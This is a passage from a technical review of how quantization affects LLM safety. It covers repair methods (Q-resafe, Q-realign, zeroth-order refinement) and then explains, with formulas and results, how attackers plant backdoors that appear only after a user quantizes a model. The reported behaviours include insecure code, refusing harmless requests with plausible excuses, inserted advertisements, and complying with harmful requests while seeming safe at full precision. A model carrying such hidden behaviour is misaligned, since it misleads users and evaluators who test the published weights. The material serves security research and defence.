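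Every quantized model without protection gave fewer safe answers than its original. The study divides the remaining answers into harmful and invalid (nonsensical) ones. In Korean, GPTQ raised Llama's share of invalid answers from 58.1% to 72.2%, while its share of harmful answers fell from 26.3% to 20.5%, so Llama lost its ability to answer in Korean more than it lost its refusals.

Gemma's losses in Korean look more like a real safety problem. Its harmful answers rose from 40.8% to 46.6% under GPTQ and to 45.0% under AWQ. Qwen's harmful answers in Korean rose from 10.5% to 13.7% under GPTQ, and its invalid answers rose by a similar amount. Quantization therefore seems to weaken refusals more outside English, though by less than the table suggests. The 8-bit methods LLM.int8() and FP8 stayed closer to the originals, usually within about 2 points.

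The last column is hard to believe for Llama. Keeping weights unchanged should bring a quantized model closer to the original, but the protected model's share of safe answers was 51 points higher than the original's in Korean and 57 points higher in Arabic. The original gave invalid answers 58% of the time in Korean, which suggests a problem with how it generated text, perhaps a prompt format that wasn't used for the protected model. The protected Gemma and Qwen models also gave more safe answers than their originals, though by smaller margins, so the column is poor evidence of how much safety the protected weights preserve.

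### Repairing a quantized model with its original's answers

*Q-resafe* repairs a model after quantization. For each prompt x, the original model writes an answer y_w and the quantized model writes an answer y_l. The method labels the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected, so nobody has to judge them. It then trains the quantized model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers:

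loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the model being repaired, π₀ is the quantized model before the repair, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the original's answer and halves that of the quantized model's answer, then with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Because the loss depends on ratios to π₀, it also discourages the model from moving far from where it started.

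The method updates only the weights with the highest SNIP scores:

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the negative log-probability of an answer. The score estimates how much L would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.12 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.06, while a weight of 0.82 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only about 0.008. The important weights shift during training, so the software recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps. It learns the changes as a LoRA adapter and rounds them to the quantized model's format.

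The table shows the results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat after one pass over UltraChat.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% (default) | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

On this test, the repair took 1.2 GPU-hours and reduced attack success to 1.8%, close to the original model's 0.3%. Attack success rose to 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits, but the other quantizers had rates between 37% and 82% at 2 bits.

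The case for updating only selected weights is weaker. *Q-resafe* updates only safety-critical weights to leave the model's other abilities alone. But by default it updates 60% of the model's weights, and helpfulness was highest when it updated all of them, so the selection mainly saves time.

A comparison with ordinary DPO supports this. Starting from a model quantized with LLM-QAT, ordinary DPO reached an attack success rate of 1.5% in 9.6 GPU-hours, while *Q-resafe* reached 1.6% in 1.2. Starting from a QLoRA model, both reached 2.4%, ordinary DPO in 3.8 GPU-hours and *Q-resafe* in 1.2. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on good answers without contrasting them with bad ones, left attack success at 12.4% for the LLM-QAT model and 26.9% for the QLoRA model. The safety improvement therefore seems to come mostly from the preference pairs. Updating every weight took only 2.1 hours in the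 table above, so selecting which weights to update may not explain all the time saved over ordinary DPO, although the two experiments used different data.

UltraChat contains harmless conversations, so the repair restored refusals without training on dangerous requests. A model's answers to harmless prompts may carry enough of its general behaviour to bring back its refusals, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. The repair was less complete with the harmful datasets from the calibration experiment. With 100 openly harmful examples, the repaired copy of Llama was still at about 14%, though the unrepaired copies were far worse.

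*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes a related repair that projects a quantized model's LoRA adapter back onto directions associated with safe behaviour.

### Using quantization to undo damage from fine-tuning

Q-realign, a method from Tan and colleagues, uses quantization to restore the refusals that earlier fine-tuning weakened. It uses this step because companies that fine-tune a chat model for their own task will probably quantize it anyway.

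The first step is to record how the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones before fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues collect the original chat model's activations on 500 prompts of each kind and train a linear classifier, called a probe, for every layer. The probe computes w·h + b from the layer's activations h. A positive value means the activations are on the harmful side, where the original model tends to refuse. The probes classified more than 90% of test prompts correctly in every layer.

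Q-realign then quantizes the fine-tuned model one layer at a time. It leaves the original weights fixed and learns two kinds of parameter for each layer. Smoothing parameters shift some of the range of the activations into the weights, which makes outliers easier to round. Clipping parameters limit the range of the weights, so the remaining values get finer steps but the largest ones are cut off. The method chooses both by minimizing

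(1 − y) · ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y · λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

where Ŵ and ĥ are the quantized weights and activations, y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and λ sets the strength of the safety term. For harmless prompts, only the first term counts, and it keeps the layer's output as it was. For harmful prompts, only the second counts. Apart from λ, its value is 2.13 when the probe gives −2 and 0.13 when it gives +2, so the quantizer gains by moving the activations to the side where the original model refused.

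Calibration uses 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, and doesn't require model answers to the harmful prompts. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny at 8 bits, so the clipping probably causes much of the steering effect.

The table shows results for three models after fine-tuning on general instructions, of which 10% were malicious. The quantized models use 8 bits for weights and activations. Accuracy is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

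| Model | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, Q-realign | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

Across five versions of Llama-2, with 0 to 20% malicious data, harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6% on average, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The process needed 7 GB of memory and took 1.4 GPU-hours on an A6000, or about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

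PTST, a much simpler defence, did nearly as well. It removes the safety prompt during fine-tuning and puts it back when people use the model. This takes no extra computing time and reduced harmful answers to 12.7% on average. Unlike Q-realign, PTST changes the fine-tuning itself, so it can't help someone who receives a model that has already been fine-tuned.

Q-realign works less well at 4 bits. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama's harmful answers fell to 13.6% and accuracy to 45.4%. With both at 4 bits, harmful answers fell to 2.9%, but accuracy was 28.4%, close to chance on a test with four options. Tan and colleagues rightly call this low rate of harmful answers meaningless, because the model has lost much of its ability to answer anything. The same happened at 8 bits when they calibrated on harmful prompts alone, since nothing preserved the model's ordinary behaviour.

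### Safety training that anticipates rounding

A developer could also prepare a model for compression before releasing it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, do this with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to improve a model without computing gradients. At each step it adds a small random change βv to the weights θ, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses:

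estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

This method measures the loss at points near the current weights, whereas ordinary training measures it only at the current weights. It therefore favours weights that stay safe when changed slightly. If rounding then changes the weights only a little, the model should still refuse harmful requests.

Because the method is too slow to replace ordinary safety training, Liu and colleagues first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of that training. They then applied the method to the layers where noise and quantization weakened safety most. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench.

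| Model | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| After refining selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| After refining all layers | not given | 6.7% | 14.0% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in the last column. The refinement improved the result a little further and added only 152 seconds to the 1,147 seconds of training. Refining only selected layers worked better than refining every layer when weights and activations were both at 4 bits, but worse when only the weights were. The full procedure lowered the unquantized model's average on 11 general tasks by 1.2 points, mostly because of the ordinary safety training.

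Training on random changes may also prepare a model poorly for rounding. In the same experiments, adding the weakest random noise to the weights raised the original model's perplexity from 8.3 to 10.4 and its attack success to 14.7%. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity less, to 9.0, but raised attack success more, to 21.0%. This agrees with Kaya's finding that the exact pattern of rounding errors matters more for refusals than their size. Training on the actual rounding errors might therefore protect refusals better than training on noise.

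### Data, cost and untested attacks

The methods start from different models and use different tests, so their attack success rates can't be ranked, but their requirements are easier to compare.

| Method | Data | Other model needed | Reported cost | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 128 Wikipedia samples | Pre-trained version | 26 minutes, against 22 for OSTQuant | −1.1 to +0.2 points compared with OSTQuant |
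| Critical Weight Protection | 128 examples from each of four datasets, one of them harmful | None | About 2.8 times the memory of plain 4-bit weights | No clear loss |
| *Q-resafe* | Ordinary prompts | Original model or another aligned one | 1.2 GPU-hours | MT-Bench rose from 6.4 to 7.1 |
| Q-realign | 1,000 prompts for the probes, 200 for calibration | Chat model before fine-tuning | 1.4 GPU-hours | −0.7 points on average at 8 bits |
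| Zeroth-order refinement | Safety training data | None | 152 seconds after safety training | −1.2 points, including the safety training |

Q-resafe has the strongest results on refusals at 4 bits, but it requires the original model and a short training run. The contrastive loss is easier to add to an existing quantizer, though its gains were smaller and were measured on a less relevant test. Q-realign suits companies that want to run their own fine-tuned models at 8 bits.

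All five methods were tested mainly on fixed lists of harmful requests. The tests of Q-resafe and Critical Weight Protection also tried many sampling settings and counted the worst results, which is harder to withstand but isn't tailored to the defence. An adaptive attacker would study the compressed model and design prompts against it. Q-realign, for example, relies on a linear boundary in each layer, and a prompt that kept the activations on the harmless side might get past it. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* lists the lack of adaptive jailbreak tests among its limitations, and the other methods have the same gap. Their low attack success rates are therefore better evidence of safety under ordinary misuse than against a determined attacker.

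Unnecessary refusals are another gap in the testing. General tests such as MT-Bench and MMLU contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so an overcautious model could still do well on them. This is a particular concern for the contrastive loss, which can reward exaggeration, and for Q-realign, which deliberately pushes some activations towards refusal. Kaya's 4-bit Llama showed that a fall in attack success doesn't always mean a model has become better at recognizing harm.

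### When the original model is poorly aligned

Most of these methods use an existing model as the standard of good behaviour, so they inherit its faults. The contrastive loss copies the chat model's most likely tokens, whether they begin a refusal or an answer. Critical Weight Protection leaves the weights it protects unchanged. Q-realign can restore the refusals a model gave before fine-tuning, but if the model had never learned to refuse, moving activations towards its "harmful" side would achieve little.

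*Q-resafe* could make a model less safe on some prompts. It treats the original model's answer as the better one regardless of content. Kaya observed that quantization sometimes turns a harmful reply into a refusal. On such a prompt, the repair would reward the harmful reply and penalize the refusal. Even when the repair works as intended, it is designed only to restore the original's level of safety. Gemma-7B complied with 9.2% of harmful requests before quantization, and its repaired copy complied with about 10%.

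*Q-resafe* suggests that another well-aligned model could write the preferred answers if the original is unavailable. This would also make sense if the original is available but unsafe, although the repair would then be ordinary safety training and might change the model's style and knowledge. Liu and colleagues' approach doesn't have this problem because it adds safety training before compression. Their final 4-bit model complied with fewer harmful requests than the full-precision original. None of the five methods checks for deliberately planted behaviour, and a method that faithfully copies the original could copy that behaviour too.

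## Models built to turn harmful when quantized

Unlearning can fail after quantization because the developer's training leaves many weights inside their rounding intervals. An attacker can cause the same failure on purpose by training harmful behaviour into a model, then training it out while keeping every weight inside its interval. The published model behaves well, but the harmful behaviour returns when a user quantizes it. Harmful behaviour that stays dormant until someone quantizes or prunes the model is called a compression-triggered backdoor. Researchers had built these backdoors into small image classifiers by 2021 and into language models by 2024.

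### Image classifiers in 2021

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) retrained four small networks to work normally at 32 bits and fail at lower precision. At 32 bits, one of them, ResNet18, correctly classified 93.2% of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. At 8 bits it scored 10.0%, no better than guessing, while an ordinary ResNet18 lost no accuracy. The damage could also be limited to one class. At 8 bits, a MobileNetV2 network's accuracy on one class fell from 95.6% to zero, but it still classified 91.1% of the other images correctly.

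The same study planted backdoors that also needed a trigger, a white square in the corner of the image. The altered ResNet18 gave the attacker's chosen answer on 11.3% of marked images at 32 bits, about the rate expected by chance, and on 99.2% at 8 bits.

These attacks had limits. Hong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the victim's set-up, including the training data. A model prepared for quantization with one scale per layer did not misbehave when the user gave each channel its own scale, although a model prepared for per-channel scales did misbehave with one scale per layer. Fine-tuning the whole network on a little clean data removed the effect, but retraining only the last layer for a new task left it in place. One network retrained this way scored about 74% at full precision but 20% to 24% once quantized.

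*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a backdoor can get past a security check. A malicious trainer submits a model, a repository scans it for backdoors, and a developer who trusts the scan compresses the model and puts it in a product. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the trigger worked on an average of 74% to nearly 100% of marked images after 8-bit quantization, and about as well after pruning. In some cases, success varied widely between training runs, so the attacker could not count on it every time.

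The developer's calibration data also affected the attack's success. The attack relied only on the rounding of the weights, but the developer's software also rounded the activations, using sample images to set their range. When those samples were photographs of house numbers instead of traffic signs, the attack's success rate fell from 88.1% to 56.5% on one traffic-sign network but by only one percentage point on another.

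On the three CIFAR-10 networks, one backdoor detector scored between 0.49 and 0.87 at full precision and between 0.89 and 1.00 after quantization. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector therefore sometimes did better than guessing on the full-precision models, but it worked much better on the quantized versions, which are the ones people would actually run.

Both teams trained the full-precision and quantized behaviour at the same time. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, found this unstable, so they first planted the backdoor and then removed it from the full-precision model only. Their attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones. Google's team confirmed that no change to the toolkit would fix the problem, because it comes from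 quantization itself.

Ma and colleagues also explain why a careful user might still test the original model instead of the quantized one. Many detectors need information that a quantized file doesn't readily provide, and a user who makes several quantized versions would have to test each one.

### What the attacker and the user control

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this attack on language models, building on the two-step approach in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. The attacker alters an open model and uploads the full-precision weights to a sharing site such as Hugging Face. The attacker can study the common quantization programs but can't change them, and can't control whether a user quantizes the model or which method the user picks.

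The user downloads the model and quantizes it with standard, unmodified software. In the Transformers library, this takes only a few extra settings at load time. Any benchmark scores the user checks beforehand are usually for the full-precision version, which the attacker has made safe.

In QuRA, by contrast, the model is clean and the attacker alters the quantization software. Switching to trusted software doesn't stop an attack built into the model, because the software is already working correctly. But the attacker has to persuade people to download the altered model. As *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) points out, such attacks assume the attacker controls either the full base weights or the quantization process. Someone who quantizes the original developer's release is exposed only if that developer is malicious or the files have been replaced.

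### Why the quantized model stays the same

The attack works because many full-precision models round to the same quantized model. The block from the first section had the weights 0.82, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.05. With 4-bit rounding, the last three become −0.351, 0.117 and 0. If the first input is 0 on some prompt and the other three are 1, the quantized block outputs −0.351 + 0.117 + 0 = −0.234.

If the last three weights change to −0.30, 0.17 and 0.05, each stays inside its interval, so the quantized block is identical and still outputs −0.234. But the full-precision output moves from −0.24 to −0.08. If the model inserts an advertisement when the output is below −0.2, the quantized model still inserts one and the full-precision model no longer does. Other weights can produce any full-precision output between about −0.41 and −0.06 without changing the quantized block.

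Egashira and colleagues write the intervals in a form that covers LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. Let M be the largest absolute weight in a block, and let a₁, a₂, … be the format's levels, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A weight that rounds to level aⱼ can move anywhere between

M · (aⱼ₋₁ + aⱼ)/2 and M · (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2

These are the midpoints between neighbouring levels. At the lowest and highest levels, the level itself replaces the missing midpoint. The weight that sets M has to stay fixed. For the example block, the formula gives the same intervals as the table in the first section.

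If every weight stays inside its interval, the quantized model has exactly the same stored integers as the one the attacker started with. The full-precision model isn't guaranteed to behave well, because the intervals might be too narrow to contain a well-behaved model. Only experiments can show whether they contain one.

Egashira and colleagues confirmed in one experiment that the intervals are essential. They trained StarCoder-1B, a small code-writing model, to write insecure code and then retrained it to write secure code. When they kept the weights inside their intervals, the full-precision model wrote secure code at least 53.2 percentage points more often than any quantized version. When they let the weights move freely, the gap disappeared because the retraining also removed the insecure behavior from the quantized versions. The effects of ordinary corrective training can therefore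 survive quantization, although much of the unlearning in Zhang and colleagues' tests did not.

### Why 8 bits gives no protection

The attack also works at 8 bits, even though 8-bit quantization mostly kept the developer's changes in the unlearning experiments. The intervals are much narrower at 8 bits, by a factor of about 18 in the example block, but the attacker can coordinate the shifts.

In principle, coordinated weight shifts at 8 bits can change an output more than random shifts at 4 bits, because random shifts mostly cancel. If an output adds up 4,096 weights with equal inputs, and each weight shifts by the same small amount, the total shift is typically about 64 times a single shift (the square root of 4,096) when the directions are random, and 4,096 times a single shift when they are all the same.

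The narrower intervals still have a drawback for the attacker. An attack on several formats at once must keep every weight in the range where the intervals for all of them overlap. At full precision, StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 79.8% of the time when the attack covered LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 together, and about 95% when it covered only one of the 4-bit formats. The quantized versions were equally insecure in both cases.

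### Insecure code, refusals and advertisements

The first test used an automatic code scanner to measure how often a model's code was free of four well-known kinds of security flaw. One of these was SQL injection, in which a program lets an outsider's input run as a database command. The table shows the share of secure answers.

| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
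|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder-3B | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| StarCoder-7B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |

Three of the four attacked models wrote more secure code at full precision than the originals did, which could attract users who care about security. Quantization alone doesn't explain the attacked models' drop in security, since the original StarCoder-3B went only from 70.5% to 69.7% under LLM.int8().

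Ordinary coding tests would not have revealed the problem either. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, StarCoder-3B solved 20.2% before the attack and 19.8% after it was attacked and quantized to 8 bits. The tasks behind the 2.8% figure were chosen to invite the same four flaws that the attack had planted, so the figure does not mean that almost all of the model's code is dangerous.

The other two tests used 1,500 everyday instructions. The attacker wanted the quantized model to refuse harmless requests with a plausible reason in one test, and to mention McDonald's in the other. The table shows how often the attacked models did each.

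| Planted behaviour | Model | Full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Phi-2 | 0.7% | 24.9% | 23.4% | 29.3% |
| | Gemma-2B | 0.7% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| Mentioning McDonald's | Phi-2 | 0.1% | 43.4% | 35.7% | 45.3% |
| | Gemma-2B | 0.1% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |

Quantization itself may account for a little of the highest refusal rate, since a Gemma model without the attack refused 5.0% of the instructions under FP4. It doesn't explain the advertising result, because quantized models without the attack mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.07% of replies.

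The refusal attack is the weakest of the three, and even at its best it left most requests answered.

### Attacks on safety-trained models

StarCoder, Phi-2 and Gemma-2B were mostly base models with little or no safety training. Egashira and colleagues therefore repeated the advertising attack on Phi-3-mini, a chat model that Microsoft had trained for safety. The attacked model mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of replies at full precision, 72.3% under LLM.int8(), 46.7% under FP4 and 51.2% under NF4. At full precision it scored 70.6% on MMLU, compared with 70.7% for the original model.

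They conclude that safety training alone is not enough to stop the attack. That is true, but their test is easy for the attacker because safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, not to avoid mentioning a restaurant. A harder test is whether an attacker can hide the loss of refusals until the model is quantized.

In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, Dong, Li and Guo (2025) built models that declined harmful requests at full precision and complied with more than 90% of them after quantization. They also designed a version to keep this hidden behaviour after a user fine-tunes it, and report that it did. Fine-tuning had removed the hidden behaviour from the 2021 image classifiers.

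In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on newer chat models and added a stronger method. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B complied with the harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Version of the model | Full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Egashira and colleagues' method | 5.4% | 82.1% | 85.4% | 88.9% |
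| Dong and colleagues' method | 2.1% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Song and colleagues' method | 2.5% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 96.2% |

Song and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. This can overstate the harm, as the gap between keyword counts and judges' ratings in Kadadekar's audit showed. But it can hardly explain a rise in measured compliance from about 3% to more than 80%, since the unattacked model scored below 5% on the same measure in every format. Two of the three attacked models looked slightly safer than the original at full precision, so a refusal test on the published weights would have favoured them.

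For advertising, the 2024 method reached only 23% to 25% on Llama, compared with 66% to 75% on Gemma-2B. The newer method reached 69% to 76% on Llama, so the lower figures reflected a weakness in the older method. A model that resists one version of the attack may still be vulnerable to a later version.

### Why larger weights make the attack easier

In the code test, the gap between full-precision and quantized behaviour reached 80.1 points for Phi-2 and 56.3 points for StarCoder-1B. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to weight size. The largest weight in a block sets the scale, and Phi-2 has more large weights, so its rounding intervals are almost twice as wide as StarCoder-1B's.

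One large weight lets the attacker change every other weight in the block more. If the largest weight in the example block were 1.64 instead of 0.82, the step would double from 0.117 to 0.234. A weight that rounds to zero could then move between −0.117 and 0.117 instead of between −0.059 and 0.059.

The comparison involves only two models, and Phi-2 has more than twice as many weights as StarCoder-1B, which gives an attacker more weights to adjust, whatever their magnitude. But a second result supports the explanation. Limiting the attack to one 4-bit format made it much more effective on StarCoder-1B but made almost no difference on Phi-2, as expected if Phi-2's intervals were already wide enough at 8 bits.

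If the explanation is right, developers could make their models harder to attack by keeping weights small during training. Egashira and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. They found that adding a suitable amount of random noise to the weights before quantizing removed the planted behaviour in one model.

### How far the 2024 results reach

The largest model in the 2024 tests had 7 billion weights, and Egashira and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to try models with 70 billion. Song and colleagues' models were smaller, with 1 to 3 billion. The interval argument applies to models of any size, and a larger model has more weights to adjust, so there is little reason to expect larger models to resist the attack. Preparing a 3-billion-weight model for the code attack took about three hours, so time is not much of an obstacle for small models.

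The more important limit is the type of quantization, since all of these language-model attacks used LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. Calibrated methods are harder to attack because GPTQ, for example, has no fixed interval for each weight that an attacker could compute in advance. According to the 2024 study, which did not test such methods, one party usually runs them and distributes the finished model, so the victim may never quantize anything. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira and colleagues, later extended the attacks to GGUF, and *Widening the Gap*, from 2026, extended them to GPTQ and AWQ.

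The planted behaviour in the language models was also easy to notice once active, because it needed no secret trigger. Anyone who tried the quantized model on a few dozen ordinary prompts would have seen the advertisements. Insecure code is harder to spot without a scanner, and lost refusals show up only when someone sends harmful requests. Even a user who tested the quantized model could miss a backdoor that needed both quantization and a trigger, such as a secret phrase or the white square in the 2021 image tests.

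## The same attack on GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ

The 2024 attacks relied on exact rounding intervals, which an attacker can't calculate for GGUF's main formats, GPTQ or AWQ. This stopped the 2024 version, but by 2026 researchers had found ways to make the attack work on all three.

### How k-quants choose a scale

GGUF covers several families of formats. The simplest formats round each weight to a grid set by the extreme values in its block. K-quants, the most widely used, search for a scale that reproduces the weights accurately and need no calibration data (sample text). According to Egashira and colleagues, I-quants do use calibration data and are designed to keep the model's activations close to the original ones.

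In a k-quant, 256 weights form a superblock. The 4-bit and 5-bit formats divide it into eight subblocks of 32 weights, and the other formats into 16 subblocks of 16. Each subblock has its own scale s. In the 2-bit, 4-bit and 5-bit formats, each subblock also has an offset m, so the levels don't have to be centred on zero. A stored integer q represents the weight s·q + m.

In the 4-bit format, the software first spreads the levels evenly between the subblock's smallest and largest weights. It then tries slightly different scales, rounds the weights with each one, and solves for the s and m that minimize

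Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − (s·qᵢ + m))²

where xᵢ is the original weight and wᵢ is its importance, which is greater for larger weights. The software keeps the best result. It then quantizes the scales and offsets as well, and rounds all the weights one last time.

The block from the first section, with weights of 0.82, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.05, shows why this defeats the 2024 method. Sixteen levels spread from −0.31 to 0.82 are 0.075 apart, and the four weights become the integers 15, 0, 6 and 3. If all four weights count equally, the best fit for those integers is a scale of 0.0745 and an offset of −0.302. If an attacker changes 0.12 to 0.14, the integers and the largest and smallest weights stay the same, but the best offset moves to −0.297, which shifts all four quantized values.

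In the 2024 attack, the attacker could fix the scale by keeping the largest weight constant. Here every weight affects the scale and offset, so the attacker can't calculate a separate interval for each one. When Egashira and colleagues tried the 2024 attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B in the 6-bit format, the planted advertisement appeared in 0.1% of replies both before and after quantization.

### Approximate intervals are enough

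*Mind the Gap* solves this with intervals that usually preserve the quantized weight. During the clean-up training, a weight may move only between its original value and its quantized one. In the example, 0.12 becomes 0.145 after quantization, so the weight may rise as far as 0.145 but not fall below 0.12. Such moves bring the weights closer to their quantized values, so quantizing them again is likely to give the same result. The attacker also freezes the weights that most influence the scales and offsets, which leaves about 76% to 82% of the weights free to move.

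This doesn't guarantee the same quantized model. Suppose two weights of −1 and 1 share the level 0. Moving them to −0.2 and 0.4 brings both closer to 0, but the level with the smallest squared error is now 0.1. The second round of quantization helps the attacker because it rounds the scales and offsets, which often removes small changes in them. When Egashira and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B's weights at random within their intervals, the share that ended up with a different quantized value ranged from 1.7% in the 6-bit format to 15.1% in the 2-bit one.

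Keeping the scales stable was essential. The 5-bit version of an attacked Llama-3.1-8B mentioned McDonald's in 84.6% of its replies when the influential weights were held fixed, but in 1.7% when all the weights could change.

For LLM.int8() and NF4, where both kinds of interval are available, approximate intervals are three to four times narrower than exact ones. That leaves less room to hide the behaviour at full precision. In an attack on LLM.int8(), the full-precision Qwen2.5-3B wrote secure code 87.9% of the time with exact intervals and 73.5% with approximate ones. The original model scored 69.3%, so neither attacked version would have looked suspicious.

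### Results for Llama-3.1-8B

Egashira and colleagues tested nine k-quant formats. In a name such as Q4_K_M, K stands for k-quant, and the last letter (S, M or L) shows how many layers get extra bits. They first prepared a separate model for each of five formats, then a single model for all nine. The table shows both results for the five formats, with the single model's score second.

| Version | Secure code | Refuses harmless requests | Mentions McDonald's |
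|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Attacked, full precision | 99.7–100% / 100% | 1.4–1.7% / 1.6% | 0.6–0.7% / 0.9% |
| Attacked, Q2_K | 19.9% / 23.1% | 29.3% / 26.6% | 48.5% / 25.1% |
| Attacked, Q3_K_M | 13.5% / 27.3% | 25.3% / 24.6% | 78.1% / 57.9% |
| Attacked, Q4_K_M | 20.0% / 36.1% | 24.2% / 23.4% | 86.9% / 77.1% |
| Attacked, Q5_K_M | 17.9% / 32.6% | 21.7% / 22.1% | 84.6% / 82.7% |
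| Attacked, Q6_K | 19.0% / 30.8% | 25.9% / 23.5% | 80.5% / 55.9% |

Quantizing to more bits gave little protection. Each extra bit roughly halves the width of the intervals, so they are about 15 times narrower at 6 bits than at 2. The insecure-code attack still worked equally well at both. As in 2024, the refusal attack was the weakest.

Preparing one model for many formats is harder because two formats can require a weight to move in opposite directions. If a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.117 in one format and 0.145 in another, the first allows only a decrease and the second only an increase. Only 4.2% of Llama's weights could move in a way that every format allowed. Egashira and colleagues therefore widened the intervals, even though this changed more of the quantized weights. The wider intervals weakened the advertising attack most, particularly in the 2-bit and 6-bit formats, but the model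 still misbehaved in all nine formats.

Ordinary tests would have shown little sign of the attack, even on the quantized copies. The Q4_K_M model that wrote insecure code solved 36.5% of the HumanEval programming tasks, compared with 37.9% for the original at full precision, and scored 64.6 on MMLU, compared with 65.9. Only the 2-bit copies were clearly worse, mostly because quantizing to 2 bits damages any model. The lowest bit widths damaged the smaller Qwen models so badly that it was difficult to plant a behaviour in them.

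### Lost refusals in Q4_K_M

Q4_K_M looked like one of the safer 4-bit choices in Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, but those tests used models that nobody had tampered with. They don't show that the format is safe when an attacker has prepared a model for it. Egashira and colleagues prepared four safety-trained chat models in this way and measured how often each complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, Q4_K_M |
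|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0% | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.7% | 14.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

At full precision, both Llama models looked safer than the originals, like two of the attacked models in Song and colleagues' comparison. Quality tests on the quantized copies would not have revealed much either. Qwen2.5-3B's MMLU score fell from 66.2 to 64.8, and the other three models' scores changed by about a point or less. The quantized copies refused fewer harmless requests than the full-precision ones, so a test for unnecessary refusals would have shown an improvement.

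### Weak results against GPTQ

Egashira and colleagues also tried this method on 4-bit GPTQ and on HQQ, another popular quantizer, which fits its settings without calibration data. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Target | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized | McDonald's, full precision | McDonald's, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | 89.2% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 40.2% |
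| HQQ | 88.4% | 13.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| GPTQ | 96.0% | 42.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The insecure code partly survived GPTQ, but the advertisement almost disappeared. GPTQ's calibration text can't be the whole reason, since the advertisement also disappeared under HQQ, which doesn't use any.

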